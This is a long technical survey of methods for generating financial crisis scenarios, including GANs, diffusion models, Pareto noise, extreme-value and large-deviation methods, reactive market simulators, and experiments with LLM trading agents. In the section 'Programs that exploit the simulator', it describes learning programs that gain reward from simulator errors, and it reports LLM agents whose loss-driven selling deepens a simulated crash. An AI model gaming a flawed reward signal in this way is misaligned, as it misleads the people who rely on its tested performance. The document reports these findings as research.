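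Most trading days are ordinary, so a standard discriminator mainly rewards generated data for resembling those days. Tail-GAN, which Cont and colleagues proposed in 2022, focuses training on losses by comparing real and generated data on value-at-risk and expected shortfall, the average loss on days beyond value-at-risk. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, describe it as preserving both measures across classes of portfolio strategies. Using many strategies matters because a day that ruins one fund may leave another unharmed, as market-neutral funds found in August 2007. But days beyond value-at-risk are rare, so training depends on very few observations.

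### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a computer takes a real sequence of returns *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = *α*ₜ*x*₀ + *σ*ₜ*ε*,

where a higher *t* means more noise and less of the original. A network receives *x*ₜ and *t* and learns to predict *ε*. To make a scenario, the computer starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until a plausible sequence of returns is left. Wang and Ventre (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Finance*, list stable training and high sample quality among the attractions, and slow sampling as a recurring problem.

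A developer can also label each training sequence and later request scenarios with a chosen label. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) uses "crash intensity" as the label, with patterns from 2007–2009, 2020–2021 and 2025. It aims to prepare a trading program for surprises such as the 2025 tariff crisis, but that crisis is a weak test because 2025 is one of the source periods. If a developer requested a crash more intense than any in the data, the generative model would have to extrapolate from three episodes.

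Another design generates share returns from economic data. *Diffusion Generative Models Meet Compressed Sensing, with Applications to Imaging and Finance* (2025) compresses 126 economic series into six factors that keep over 90% of the variation, generates new paths for the factors, and converts them into returns on ten large American shares. For the minimum-variance portfolio of those shares, the 1% quantile of the generated returns was about 0.6 percentage points from the real one. The fit was worse for an equally weighted portfolio. The compression keeps whatever varied most over the whole period, so it may discard a series that moves only in crises.

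Developers can also search directly for dangerous scenarios, which random sampling seldom produces. Reinforcement learning tends to find the same few repeatedly. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) uses a network that builds scenarios step by step and learns to produce high-scoring ones often without converging on just one. On data from 1996 to 2023, which include three crises, the network beat random sampling and reinforcement learning on diversity, realism and coverage of the tail. But the scores come from an imperfect model, so some scenarios may score highly only because of that model's errors.

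### Scenarios written by language models

A language model's training text covers many crises that no price table includes. In runs from August 2026, Soleimani tested two compact models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave the official forecasts for a large economy, sometimes with recent news, and asked for a severe but coherent scenario for late 2027. The model returned figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and an explanation. Each run produced 840 scenarios from 30 prompts, seven countries and four combinations of background information.

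The severity of the synthetic recessions came mostly from the prompts. Each prompt included a suggested range for the loss of growth, and GPT-5.6-luna's averages fell within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range, despite instructions not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the model's recessions became 1.6 points milder. The severity of the written story was also almost unrelated to the numbers, with a correlation of about −0.12, where a perfect match would give −1. Llama was even less consistent. In 90% of cases, the changes it stated contradicted its own figures.

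Even the apparent differences between countries arose mostly because severity was measured against official forecasts. Scenarios for the United States seemed harsher than those for Italy because the forecast for American growth was higher, so a similar recession was a larger drop from the forecast.

To turn these figures into portfolio losses, Soleimani also assumes, for the main results, that each percentage point of lost growth lowers American share prices by 3.5%. An attempt to estimate this number from 43 quarters of American data gave a relationship with the wrong sign. Soleimani concludes that firms should use language models to write the story and name the exposed sectors, and set the severity themselves. That is sensible for these models, but GPT-5.6-luna ran with its reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might be better at estimating a shock's size from its cause.

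### Why normal noise cannot produce heavy tails

Most neural generators start from normally distributed random numbers, which limits the crises they can produce. Nearly all common networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor *K*. If a network turns a random number *Z* into a return *X* = *g*(*Z*), then

|*X* − *g*(0)| ≤ *K*|*Z*|.

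When *g*(0) is close to zero, a return larger than *x* therefore requires a random number larger than *x*/*K*:

P(|*X*| > *x*) ≤ P(|*Z*| > *x*/*K*).

The right-hand side is the tail of a normal distribution. Suppose *K* is 2, with returns in per cent. A move of more than 10% needs |*Z*| above 5, which happens about six times in ten million draws. A move of more than 20% needs |*Z*| above 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. With a tail index of 3, a move of more than 20% would be only about eight times rarer than one of more than 10%. Training on data that include a 20% fall can raise *K* until such falls are common enough, but the probabilities still become negligible at some larger size.

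*Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) proves that networks made of linear pieces keep the tail of normal noise whatever data they learn from, unless their output is bounded. Bounded noise is worse: when the researchers trained a GAN with uniform noise on a very heavy-tailed distribution, it produced only values between −15 and 15. A common fix is to take the exponential of the output, which gives a heavier tail, but that tail still falls faster than any power law.

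Wiese and colleagues find the same limit in their own model. Every moment of its returns (the average of the return raised to a given power) is finite, whereas in real markets researchers generally think that some moment between the second and the fifth is infinite. Their remedy is to squeeze the extremes of past returns before training and stretch the generated returns afterwards. A generated value *U*, measured in standard deviations from the mean, becomes

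*U* exp(*δU*²/2).

With *δ* = 0.2, a value of 2 becomes 3.0, and a value of 4 becomes 19.8. The stretching grows with *U*, so the fixed limit *K* no longer applies. If *U* is normal, the result has a tail index of 1/*δ*, which is 5 here.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Huster and colleagues change the noise itself. They draw a number *V* evenly between 0 and 1 and feed the network

*Z* = (*V*^(−*ξ*) − 1)/*ξ*,

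which follows the generalised Pareto distribution of extreme value theory. They prove that if the output has no upper bound, its tail has the same *ξ* as the noise. The table shows how far the noise reaches.

| Chance of a larger draw | Normal noise | Pareto noise (*ξ* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 61.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 297 |

Training has to change as well, because some standard measures of the gap between two distributions become infinite when tails are heavy enough. Huster and colleagues take a root of the distance between points, which keeps the measure finite.

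Huster and colleagues tested the Pareto GAN on four datasets, including daily changes in individual S&P 500 shares from 1999 to 2013. It matched the tail better than three other GANs on all four. It trained on less than a tenth of the data, so the test measured how well it predicted moves larger than those it had learned from. But they split the data at random, so the training and test sets could both include days from the autumn of 2008. The result is good evidence that the network can infer the worst days of a known crisis from its milder ones, but little evidence about a crisis missing from the data.

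The method also requires estimating *ξ*, which *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) describes as statistically demanding. With 20 years of data, as in the earlier example, *ξ* could plausibly lie between 0.07 and 0.59. The noise level exceeded by one draw in 1,000 would then be anywhere from 9 to 98.

### Learning direction apart from size

A generator must reproduce which assets fall together as well as each asset's own tail, because a portfolio's loss depends on both. Suppose two banks each suffer a ruinous loss on 1% of days. Both are hit on one day in 10,000 if the losses are independent, but on one day in 100 if they always coincide, even though each bank's own tail is the same in both cases. Gupta and Deo prove that, for heavy-tailed risks, a generator gives approximately correct probabilities for all rare joint losses only if it preserves this dependence among extremes.

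Their earlier paper, *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026), offers a way to learn it. They describe each day's losses by a size and a direction. If shares lose 3% and bonds lose 4%, the size is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Far enough into a heavy tail, size becomes independent of direction and follows a power law, so a generator can handle them separately:

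1. Keep only the days whose size passes a threshold *t*, such as the largest tenth.
2. Train an ordinary generator, such as a GAN, on the directions of those days.
3. Draw a new direction from the generator, and a size *r* above *t* from the Pareto density *at*^*a*/*r*^(*a*+1), where *a* is the tail index estimated from the same days.
4. Multiply the direction by the size.

A size of 20 in the direction above would give losses of 12% and 16%. The network doesn't have to produce a heavy tail, because directions are bounded and the extreme sizes come from the Pareto formula. The paper also gives a version for lighter tails, in which the distribution of sizes depends on the direction.

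Gupta and Deo tested the heavy-tailed version on simulated data with ten risk factors and 1,000 observations, 100 of which passed the threshold. At the 99% level, the median estimate was off by 0.5% for value-at-risk and 5.7% for expected shortfall. At the 99.9% level, which only about one observation would pass, the errors were 9.3% and 17.1%. Estimates of expected shortfall at this higher level ranged from 12.8 to 37.3, while the true value was 18.7. This range leaves out some of the uncertainty because they trained the generator only once.

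They warn that the method may fail when the most extreme losses arise through a different mechanism from less extreme ones. March 2020 is a possible example, since government bonds rose at first and then fell along with shares. A generator that had learned which way assets move from moderately bad days would have shown bonds protecting the pension fund on the worst days.

### Pushing past observations outward

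*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) presents a method that generates scenarios without neural networks. The method starts with observations of several risk factors, such as losses on different assets, and a function *L* that gives the total loss for any combination of them. It aims to produce combinations with a total loss above a level *u* that the data may never have reached.

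Large-deviations theory, the study of how very unlikely events come about, provides the justification. Many combinations of shocks could cause a given huge loss, but if the loss occurs, the cause is almost certainly close to one of the most likely combinations, because the rest are exponentially rarer. Deo calls a scenario plausible if it lies near one of these most likely combinations.

**The map.** Each observation *z* has one value *z*ⱼ for each risk factor. The map multiplies that value by a stretch factor *s* raised to a power:

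*T*ⱼ(*z*) = *z*ⱼ *s*^(*κ*ⱼ), with *κ*ⱼ = log(1 + *z*ⱼ) / maxᵢ log(1 + *z*ᵢ).

*κ* is 1 for the largest value, so the map applies the full stretch to it. With *s* = 2, the point (9, 2) has powers of 1 and log 3/log 10 ≈ 0.48, so it becomes about (18, 2.8). Doubling both values would give (18, 4).

The uneven stretch allows for tails of different thickness. Suppose the chance of a loss above *x* is e^(−*x*) for one asset and e^(−*x*²) for another. Losses of 100 and 10 are then equally unlikely, each with a chance of e^(−100). Doubling both would give chances of e^(−200) and e^(−400), so the second loss would become far more extreme than the first. The map instead turns them into 200 and about 14.3, with chances of e^(−200) and roughly e^(−205), which keeps them nearly balanced. For losses of ordinary size, however, the result depends on the units. Writing the earlier losses as 0.09 and 0.02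 instead of 9 and 2 would raise the second to 2.3% rather than 2.8%.

A computer applies the map to every observation, calculates *L* for each result and keeps the results for which *L* is above *u*. These are the stress scenarios, and they all have equal weight. Deo sets *s* to the smallest value that leaves about 50 of them.

If a loss above *u* has probability *p* in the original data, its probability in the stretched data is very roughly *p*^(1/*s*^*α*), where *α* describes the heaviest of the factors' tails. With *p* = 0.001, *α* = 1.2 and *s* = 2, the stretched probability is about 0.05, so a thousand observations would yield about 50 losses above *u* instead of one.

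Deo tested the method on simulated networks, for which a million further draws could give the right answer. In one network, 30 insurers share exposure to ten risks, and the total loss is the sum of the amounts by which insurers' losses exceed their capital. Deo compared the method with two others. One resampled the large losses in the data. The other was a Gaussian copula, which used the correct distribution for each risk but linked the risks as a normal distribution would.

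For losses so large that they occur once in 1,000 draws, neither the copula nor resampling produced any stressed samples. The copula produced none in 100,000 attempts, when the true process would have produced about 100. Resampling had almost no such losses to draw from, because even 1,000 observations contain only one on average. Deo's method came close to the true distribution of stressed losses, share of insurers in distress and concentration of losses.

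In the other network, 30 banks owe one another money and face 20 outside risks. Each bank pays

*p*ⱼ = min{*d*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ + Σₖ *λ*ₖⱼ *p*ₖ},

where *d*ⱼ is what it owes, *x*ⱼ is its outside resources and *λ*ₖⱼ is the share of bank *k*'s payments that goes to it. One bank's shortfall therefore reduces what others can pay. Deo tried a hub with spokes, a core with a periphery, and a network in which every bank had links to all the others. For losses that occur once in 100 draws, the method was more accurate than both rivals in all three layouts.

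The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions, but market data may not. The method requires each risk factor to have a light tail, meaning one that falls faster than any power law, but evidence that Gupta and Deo cite suggests that financial risks have power-law tails. Total losses must also become roughly proportional to the shocks when the shocks are large, so that doubling every shock roughly doubles the loss. Defaults that spread through a fixed network can meet this condition, but it would fail if a central bank absorbed all losses beyond some level, because doubling a large shock would then not increase the loss.

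### How developers score generators

*Evaluating generative models for synthetic financial data* (Hounwanou, Ntakirutimana and Gaba, 2025) compared three generators on daily S&P 500 returns from January 2000 to March 2024. They were a combination of GARCH and a standard forecasting model (ARIMA), a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress data and reconstruct them, and TimeGAN, a GAN designed for time series. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance in the table is the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions, so lower is better. Kurtosis reflects how much of the variation comes from extreme values.

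| | KS distance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | 5.62 |
| ARIMA-GARCH | 0.128 | 4.85 |
| VAE | 0.095 | 3.18 |
| TimeGAN | 0.062 | 5.31 |

TimeGAN did best on both measures, and the VAE flattened the extremes. But Hounwanou and colleagues trained the generators on the first 70% of the period and scored them against the last 15%, which began around August 2020. The 2008 crash was in the training data and March 2020 was in the validation data, so the scores measure how closely each generator's output resembled three and a half years without a financial crisis.

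Even if the test period includes a crisis, the crisis might hardly affect such a score. Suppose one day in 1,000 is a crisis day, and a generator reproduces the other 999 perfectly but never produces a crisis. Its KS distance would be 0.001, about 60 times better than TimeGAN's. If the crisis day was a 10% fall, leaving it out would change the average daily return by 0.01 percentage points.

*Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* argues that developers should judge scenarios by how well they serve the intended risk measure and decision, since neither general resemblance nor a good fit in the tail is enough. For the pension fund, this would mean checking whether generated paths give the right cost of waiting an hour before selling.

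The training process also adds uncertainty. According to *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), training for overall resemblance leaves the rare regions exposed to noise, so a generator's tail can differ between versions saved at different points in training. The paper's proposed remedy, combining samples from several versions, can reduce this random variation but cannot correct an error that all the versions share.

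Testing directly how well a generator predicts extreme losses requires data on such losses, which are scarce. Suppose a generator predicts that the market's losses will exceed a certain level once in 1,000 days, but they actually exceed it three times as often. A 1,000-day test would still have about a 20% chance of containing no more than one such loss, which would make the generator look correct. Simulated data avoid this shortage, as in Deo's tests, but they cannot show whether real markets satisfy the assumptions.

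### Can a generator add information?

A sceptic can argue that a generator cannot tell us anything new about crises. It takes in past data *D* and random noise, and produces synthetic data *S*. The noise has nothing to do with how markets work, so *S* can depend on the true process *θ* only through *D*. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

*I*(*θ*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*θ*; *D*),

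where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However many scenarios the generator produces, they contain no more information about the true process than the data did.

Treating synthetic crises as new observations can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose waiting an hour to sell cost 10% in one recorded crisis and 30% in another. The average is 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A developer who drew 10,000 synthetic crises from these two and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.1 points, even though the synthetic crises add no new information.

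The inequality is correct, but it leaves out what the designer knew before seeing *D*. A generator also contains assumptions, which can add information that *D* lacks, though this information is only as reliable as the assumptions. If tails follow a Pareto distribution, 100 moderately bad days provide some information about losses that nobody has seen. A language model adds data from its training text. Huster and colleagues similarly argue that a GAN is useful only if it generalises sensibly beyond the data, since a bootstrap can already reproduce them.

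Those assumptions mostly do not cover participants who are absent from the data, as they would have to for the next crisis. The bootstrap repeats what past participants did. GARCH and Quant GANs assume that the process generating returns stays the same, and Gupta and Deo's method assumes that the pattern of joint losses in moderately bad markets continues in extreme ones. A language model can describe a panic among trading algorithms, but in Soleimani's study, the numbers came largely from the prompt and were converted into losses using relationships estimated from past returns.

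In the earlier example, a 5% shock grew to an 18% fall once algorithms held 90% of the market. A heavy-tailed generator trained on a market without algorithms might produce an 18% fall, but only as a very rare event, whereas with the algorithms it would follow every 5% shock. The pension fund could use that scenario to check whether it would survive an 18% fall, but not to estimate how likely one is. The generated prices would also stay the same whether the fund sold or held. Agent-based simulation tries to solve this problem by including market participants who react to the fund's trades.

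Deo's method can partly account for new participants because *L* is separate from the risk factors. A developer can build today's banks and debts into *L* and take only the shocks from the past. This works well if the shocks come from outside the market, such as storm damage to insured property. Past falls in market prices, however, already reflect the reactions of whoever was trading at the time.

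## Simulated markets that react to the algorithm

A reactive simulation is an artificial market whose participants respond to what the algorithm does. Unlike recorded or generated prices, its prices can change when the pension fund's program sells. The developer has to decide who the other participants are and how they behave, but the crisis record contains little evidence about either.

### What replay leaves out

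Exchanges keep a limit order book for each share, which lists the standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) at each price. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give an example with these bids:

| Bid price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $585.33 | 18 |
| $585.32 | 18 |
| $585.10 | 150 |
| $585.05 | 5 |
| $585.01 | 300 |

An order to sell 186 shares immediately would use up the first three bids, at an average price of $585.14, and the next seller would get $585.05 at best. The simplest backtests ignore the order book and fill the whole order at the last traded price. Balch and colleagues built a more careful replay, which submits about 41,500 orders recorded during one hour of trading, each at its original time, and lets the tested program trade against them.

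One experiment tested 100 large purchases and 100 large sales, each twice the size of the best available offer. The price jumped each time and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged.

They then placed a large order in a reactive market of 100 simulated traders, each with its own rough estimate of the share's value. They ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without, so any difference in price came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level. One reason was that the order had changed what the other traders owned, and therefore what they would pay for another share.

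The two tests used different order sizes, so they don't measure exactly how much replay understates the effect of a sale. Balch and colleagues think the lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better, but point out that nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without a particular order.

### Building a reactive simulation

**Exchange.** The trading rules are the easiest part to copy, because exchanges publish them. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a simulator in which tens of thousands of traders can send messages to a simulated exchange, in a format modelled on NASDAQ's. The exchange fills each order at the best price available, and if several offers have the same price, it takes the oldest first. According to *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ABIDES also adds delays for each trader's calculations and messages. A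 trader with computers next to the exchange can therefore react to a crash before the others hear of it.

Many simulations start with "zero-intelligence" traders, whose partly random orders provide a background of ordinary trading. Developers can add value traders, who buy when the price is below what they think a share is worth, and trend traders, who buy after rises and sell after falls. A simulated crisis also needs participants who have borrowed money and must sell when prices fall, since forced sales drove several real crises.

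The developer then shocks the market, for instance with a large sale, bad news about the share's value or the sudden withdrawal of the dealers.

**Calibration.** Finally, the developer adjusts the settings until the simulated market resembles a real one. A common method is to calculate several statistics *m*ₖ from real data, such as volatility and the frequency of large moves, and to search for the settings *θ* that minimise

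Σ *w*ₖ(*m*ₖ(*θ*) − *m*ₖ)²,

where *m*ₖ(*θ*) is the same statistic in the simulated market and *w*ₖ is its weight.

Other simulators learn participants' behaviour from recorded orders. A neural network predicts the next order from recent orders and the state of the order book. The tested program's orders become part of this input, so the simulated orders that follow can respond to them. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) combines the two approaches by placing a learned "background trader" in ABIDES beside rule-based trend and value traders.

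A learned simulator can copy ordinary trading without the developer having to guess traders' strategies, but its reactions are limited by the examples in its data. Large sales often come from traders with private information, so the network may respond to a sale by the pension fund as if it signalled bad news, even if the fund only needs cash. A sale of £100 million in a panic could also leave the order book in a state that doesn't appear in the training data.

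### Programs that exploit the simulator

A program that learns by trial and error will use any regularity that earns a reward, including one that exists only because the simulator is wrong. Balch and colleagues warn that a strategy trained in replay may exploit price patterns that would disappear if the market could respond. They tested only single large orders, so they did not show this experimentally. For example, the pension fund's program could learn to sell all its shares just before a recorded fall and buy them back at the bottom. This would earn a large reward in replay because the sale wouldn't use up the bids that other sellers needed and the purchase wouldn't push the price back up.

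Programs can learn equally bad lessons from reactive simulations. Suppose a simulator includes value traders who always buy below £100 and never run out of cash. Every crash in that market reverses, so a program trained in it would learn to borrow as much as possible and buy. This policy would produce excellent results in the simulator but would have led to ruin in 2008.

### A crash of the 2010 size with LLM agents

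In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models (GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash) trade, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded the way the models did. Each model received descriptions of a market, including the price change over the last five minutes and the profit or loss on a holding of 300 shares, and chose whether to buy, sell or hold.

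The models behaved very differently when there was no news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its holding had already lost 3%. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The simulated market trades one share for an hour, in steps of one second. The share's true value stays at $100, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below it. Apart from a little random noise, the price changes each second by

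*λ* × (shares bought − shares sold).

The price impact *λ* starts at $0.0004 a share and rises up to fivefold when prices become volatile, to reflect how order books thinned in 2010.

The crash begins when a program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so they match the program's selling when the price has fallen by 733/80 = $9.2. Without any LLM agents, the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes, much as it did in the Flash Crash.

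Wang and Saxena then added agents that each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for one of the models. The table shows the size of the largest fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs.

| Number of agents | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

The large effect therefore came from the DeepSeek agents. They sold once they were losing money, and their orders arrived while the original sale was still pushing the price down. With 400 agents, the investors they traded for ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares.

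The agents followed a table of probabilities instead of calling the model each time. Each probability came from only nine answers, so Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random 30 times and repeated the simulation. The fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. In a separate test of a news shock, live calls to Luna produced crashes in as many runs as the table did, but Wang and Saxena did not repeat this check for DeepSeek in the 2010-sized crash.

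### Loss limits that halt and loss limits that sell

Simple limits outside the model removed the amplification. One set capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost more than 3% of a full position. This brought the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents back to 9.2%. A ten-minute freeze on new orders after an unusually sharp one-minute fall had the same effect, but it was also triggered in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. A simulated version of the trading pause that American exchanges use for shares in large companies helped less, leaving a fall of 12.9%.

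A limit that triggers selling is far more dangerous than one that halts trading. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss, which automatically sells an agent's shares once they have lost 3%. Across the three models and three kinds of shock, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit and so caused further sales, as in the cascade theory of the 1987 crash. A fund would not see this cascade if it tested such a stop-loss in isolation.

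Halting works especially well in this market because the share's true value never changes and value traders always return, so holding is nearly always right. Wang and Saxena tested one exception, a sudden and lasting 8% fall in the true value. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value before it recovered. With the halt and the freeze, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value and investors did better. But in a decline as long as that of 2007 to 2009, a program that stopped trading after losing 3% would keep its shares all the way down unless a person used the halt to decide to sell.

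### Different markets with the same past

Many different sets of participants can produce the same past prices, so a good fit to those prices doesn't show that a simulator has the right participants. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) describes a study of two populations of traders in the market simulator ABIDES. Both reproduced most of the tested "stylised facts", regularities that researchers find in almost all real markets.

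Wang and Saxena's checks show how much this can matter in a crisis. Each row below changes one feature of their simulation. Without agents, all six versions produce the same crash.

| Version of the simulation | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original, DeepSeek agents | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Price impact doubled | 9.2% | 19.4% |
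| Price impact doesn't rise with volatility | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Agents decide at intervals of 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |

A developer who had seen only the crash without agents could not tell these versions apart. Data from that crash contain no information about the agents, since there were none, and little about price impact, even though it is a feature of the market. The size of the original fall depends on how fast the program sells and how much value traders buy, so *λ* does not appear in the calculation of 733/80. But *λ* matters once agents sell whole positions in bursts, because a larger *λ* lets each burst move the price further before the value traders can respond.

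Second-by-second prices from the first crash would help a developer estimate *λ*, because the price reaches its lowest level sooner when *λ* is larger. The 9.2% fall alone rules out some markets, such as one with half as many value traders, where the price would have fallen 18.4%.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. DeepSeek agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 versions that Wang and Saxena tried, and the halt and freeze together kept the crash within about one percentage point of its depth without agents.

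### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Selling shares in an hour-long crash is a different decision from withdrawing money because others might do so first. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, study the second in a version of the run-or-stay game. Fifty investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them can choose whether to redeem it now for 1 or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so every redemption hurts the investors who remain. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

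2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

If *θ* is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even when nobody else redeems, so everyone should redeem. If *θ* is above about 0.76, staying pays more than 1 even when all 29 others redeem, so everyone should stay. Between these values, the right choice depends on what the others do. At 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems but 0.79 if all the others do.

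**Q-learning investors.** Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each investor keeps a running estimate, *Q*, of what each action earns, and updates it after every round:

new *Q* = 0.9 × old *Q* + 0.1 × latest reward.

An investor usually takes the action with the higher *Q* but sometimes tries one at random. These random trials become rarer over the 500,000 rounds of training because experimenting with real money is expensive.

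When the fund always paid the amount in the formula, these investors all redeemed if *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. This is the best rule for an investor who expects the others to choose at random, as they do early in training.

Anand and colleagues then made *θ* the probability that the investments succeed. Investors who stayed received their share of a return of 2 if the investments succeeded and nothing if they failed. The average payoff was the same as before, so a rational investor who cares only about averages would behave as before. The Q-learning investors, however, learned to redeem at values of *θ* up to about 0.85, even though staying was better above 0.76 whatever the others did.

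Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five failures in a row would lower an investor's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five straight failures is about 1 in 3,000, but such a run is likely to happen over thousands of rounds. The investor then redeems and learns about staying only from its random trials. Once those become rare, the estimate hardly ever recovers. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which avoided even cold stoves after sitting on a hot one.

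Further tests support this explanation. When investors recovered 0.75 after a failure instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the value of *θ* at which they stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Giving less weight to the latest reward delayed the withdrawals. Continued exploration should also keep the estimates more accurate, but Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because training costs money. A firm can explore much more cheaply in a simulator, so the bias may be easier to avoid than they suggest, provided the simulator accurately reproduces how often funds fail.

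**LLM investors.** In the same game, 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model received a description of the payoffs, and each made a single decision. They redeemed when *θ* was low and stayed when it was high, and the risk of failure made almost no difference to their decisions. They calculated averages from the description instead of learning from experience, so a run of bad luck could not affect their choices.

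The 30 investors split in the middle range, although they all had the same instructions. At a *θ* of 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected caution, assumed that the rest would choose at random, or prepared for the worst case. Their arithmetic was nearly always right, but they disagreed about what the other investors would do. This makes withdrawals hard to predict in the range where they matter most.

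Giving each investor a slightly different private estimate of *θ* removed most of the disagreement. The models derived a cutoff as the solution, as in the run-or-stay game, and their decisions closely followed the theory. That result may not hold in a real panic, where nobody tells investors how accurate their information is or exactly what they will receive.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

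Hansen and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, studied whether LLM agents ignore their own information to copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

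Hansen and Lee gave the task to four language models released in 2024 and early 2025. In one version of the game, following the signal was always the best choice. The models followed it fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, copying earlier traders was sometimes more profitable, but the models never did so. They followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

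Ignoring earlier trades was partly a mistake. In one round, earlier traders had mostly bought and the price had reached 62. A model with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and decided to sell. If it had taken the earlier purchases into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought.

The result also depended heavily on the instructions. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was profitable, the models copied in 47% of decisions. Using red for good news and green for bad news cut the share of decisions that followed the signals from 99% to 51%. The models also differed greatly from one another. In the first version of the game, Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%.

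Hansen and Lee stress that they did not try to model a realistic market. Their narrow definition of herding excludes funds that sell at the same time because they share a model or its data, rather than because they copy one another. Relying on their signals made traders in the experiment act less alike because those signals could differ, but it could have the opposite effect in a market where everyone buys the same data.

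### Markets made up of LLM traders

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market with a persistent order book, in which LLM agents trade in rounds. A short prompt gives each agent a role, such as value investor, trend follower or market maker. One agent, told to profit from market inefficiencies, divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% to get a value of $28. The price was $29, so it offered 1,000 shares for sale at $29.50.

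The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money, and the mix of agents determined whether prices formed bubbles or responded too slowly to news. A developer could therefore produce either result by choosing the instructions. Lopez-Lira shares Danielsson's concern about agents built on similar models.

Other researchers found much calmer LLM markets. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents traded in a laboratory market where human participants have often produced bubbles. Prices stayed close to the asset's true value, and the agents' final wealth varied less than people's does. The study cautions against using LLMs as substitutes for people in such experiments, and the same caution applies to simulators of past crises, since most participants in those crises were people. By contrast, *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that markets with LLM agents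 can behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

Realistic reactions to news are weak evidence that a market simulated with language models is accurate. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) checked its simulated market against four scenarios, including an interest rate cut and an inflation shock. But a language model's training data probably includes many statements that shares tend to rise when interest rates fall. The model could reproduce that pattern from its training data and still be wrong about how much investors would sell in a crisis.

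### Why the experiments disagree

These experiments do not show whether LLM agents would calm a crisis or deepen it. Hansen and Lee's models resisted following other traders, Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the size of a crash, and the investors in *Ex Machina* did not all behave the same way. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, which involved copying other traders, selling after a loss, or guessing whether others will withdraw. A model could show any one of these behaviors without the others.

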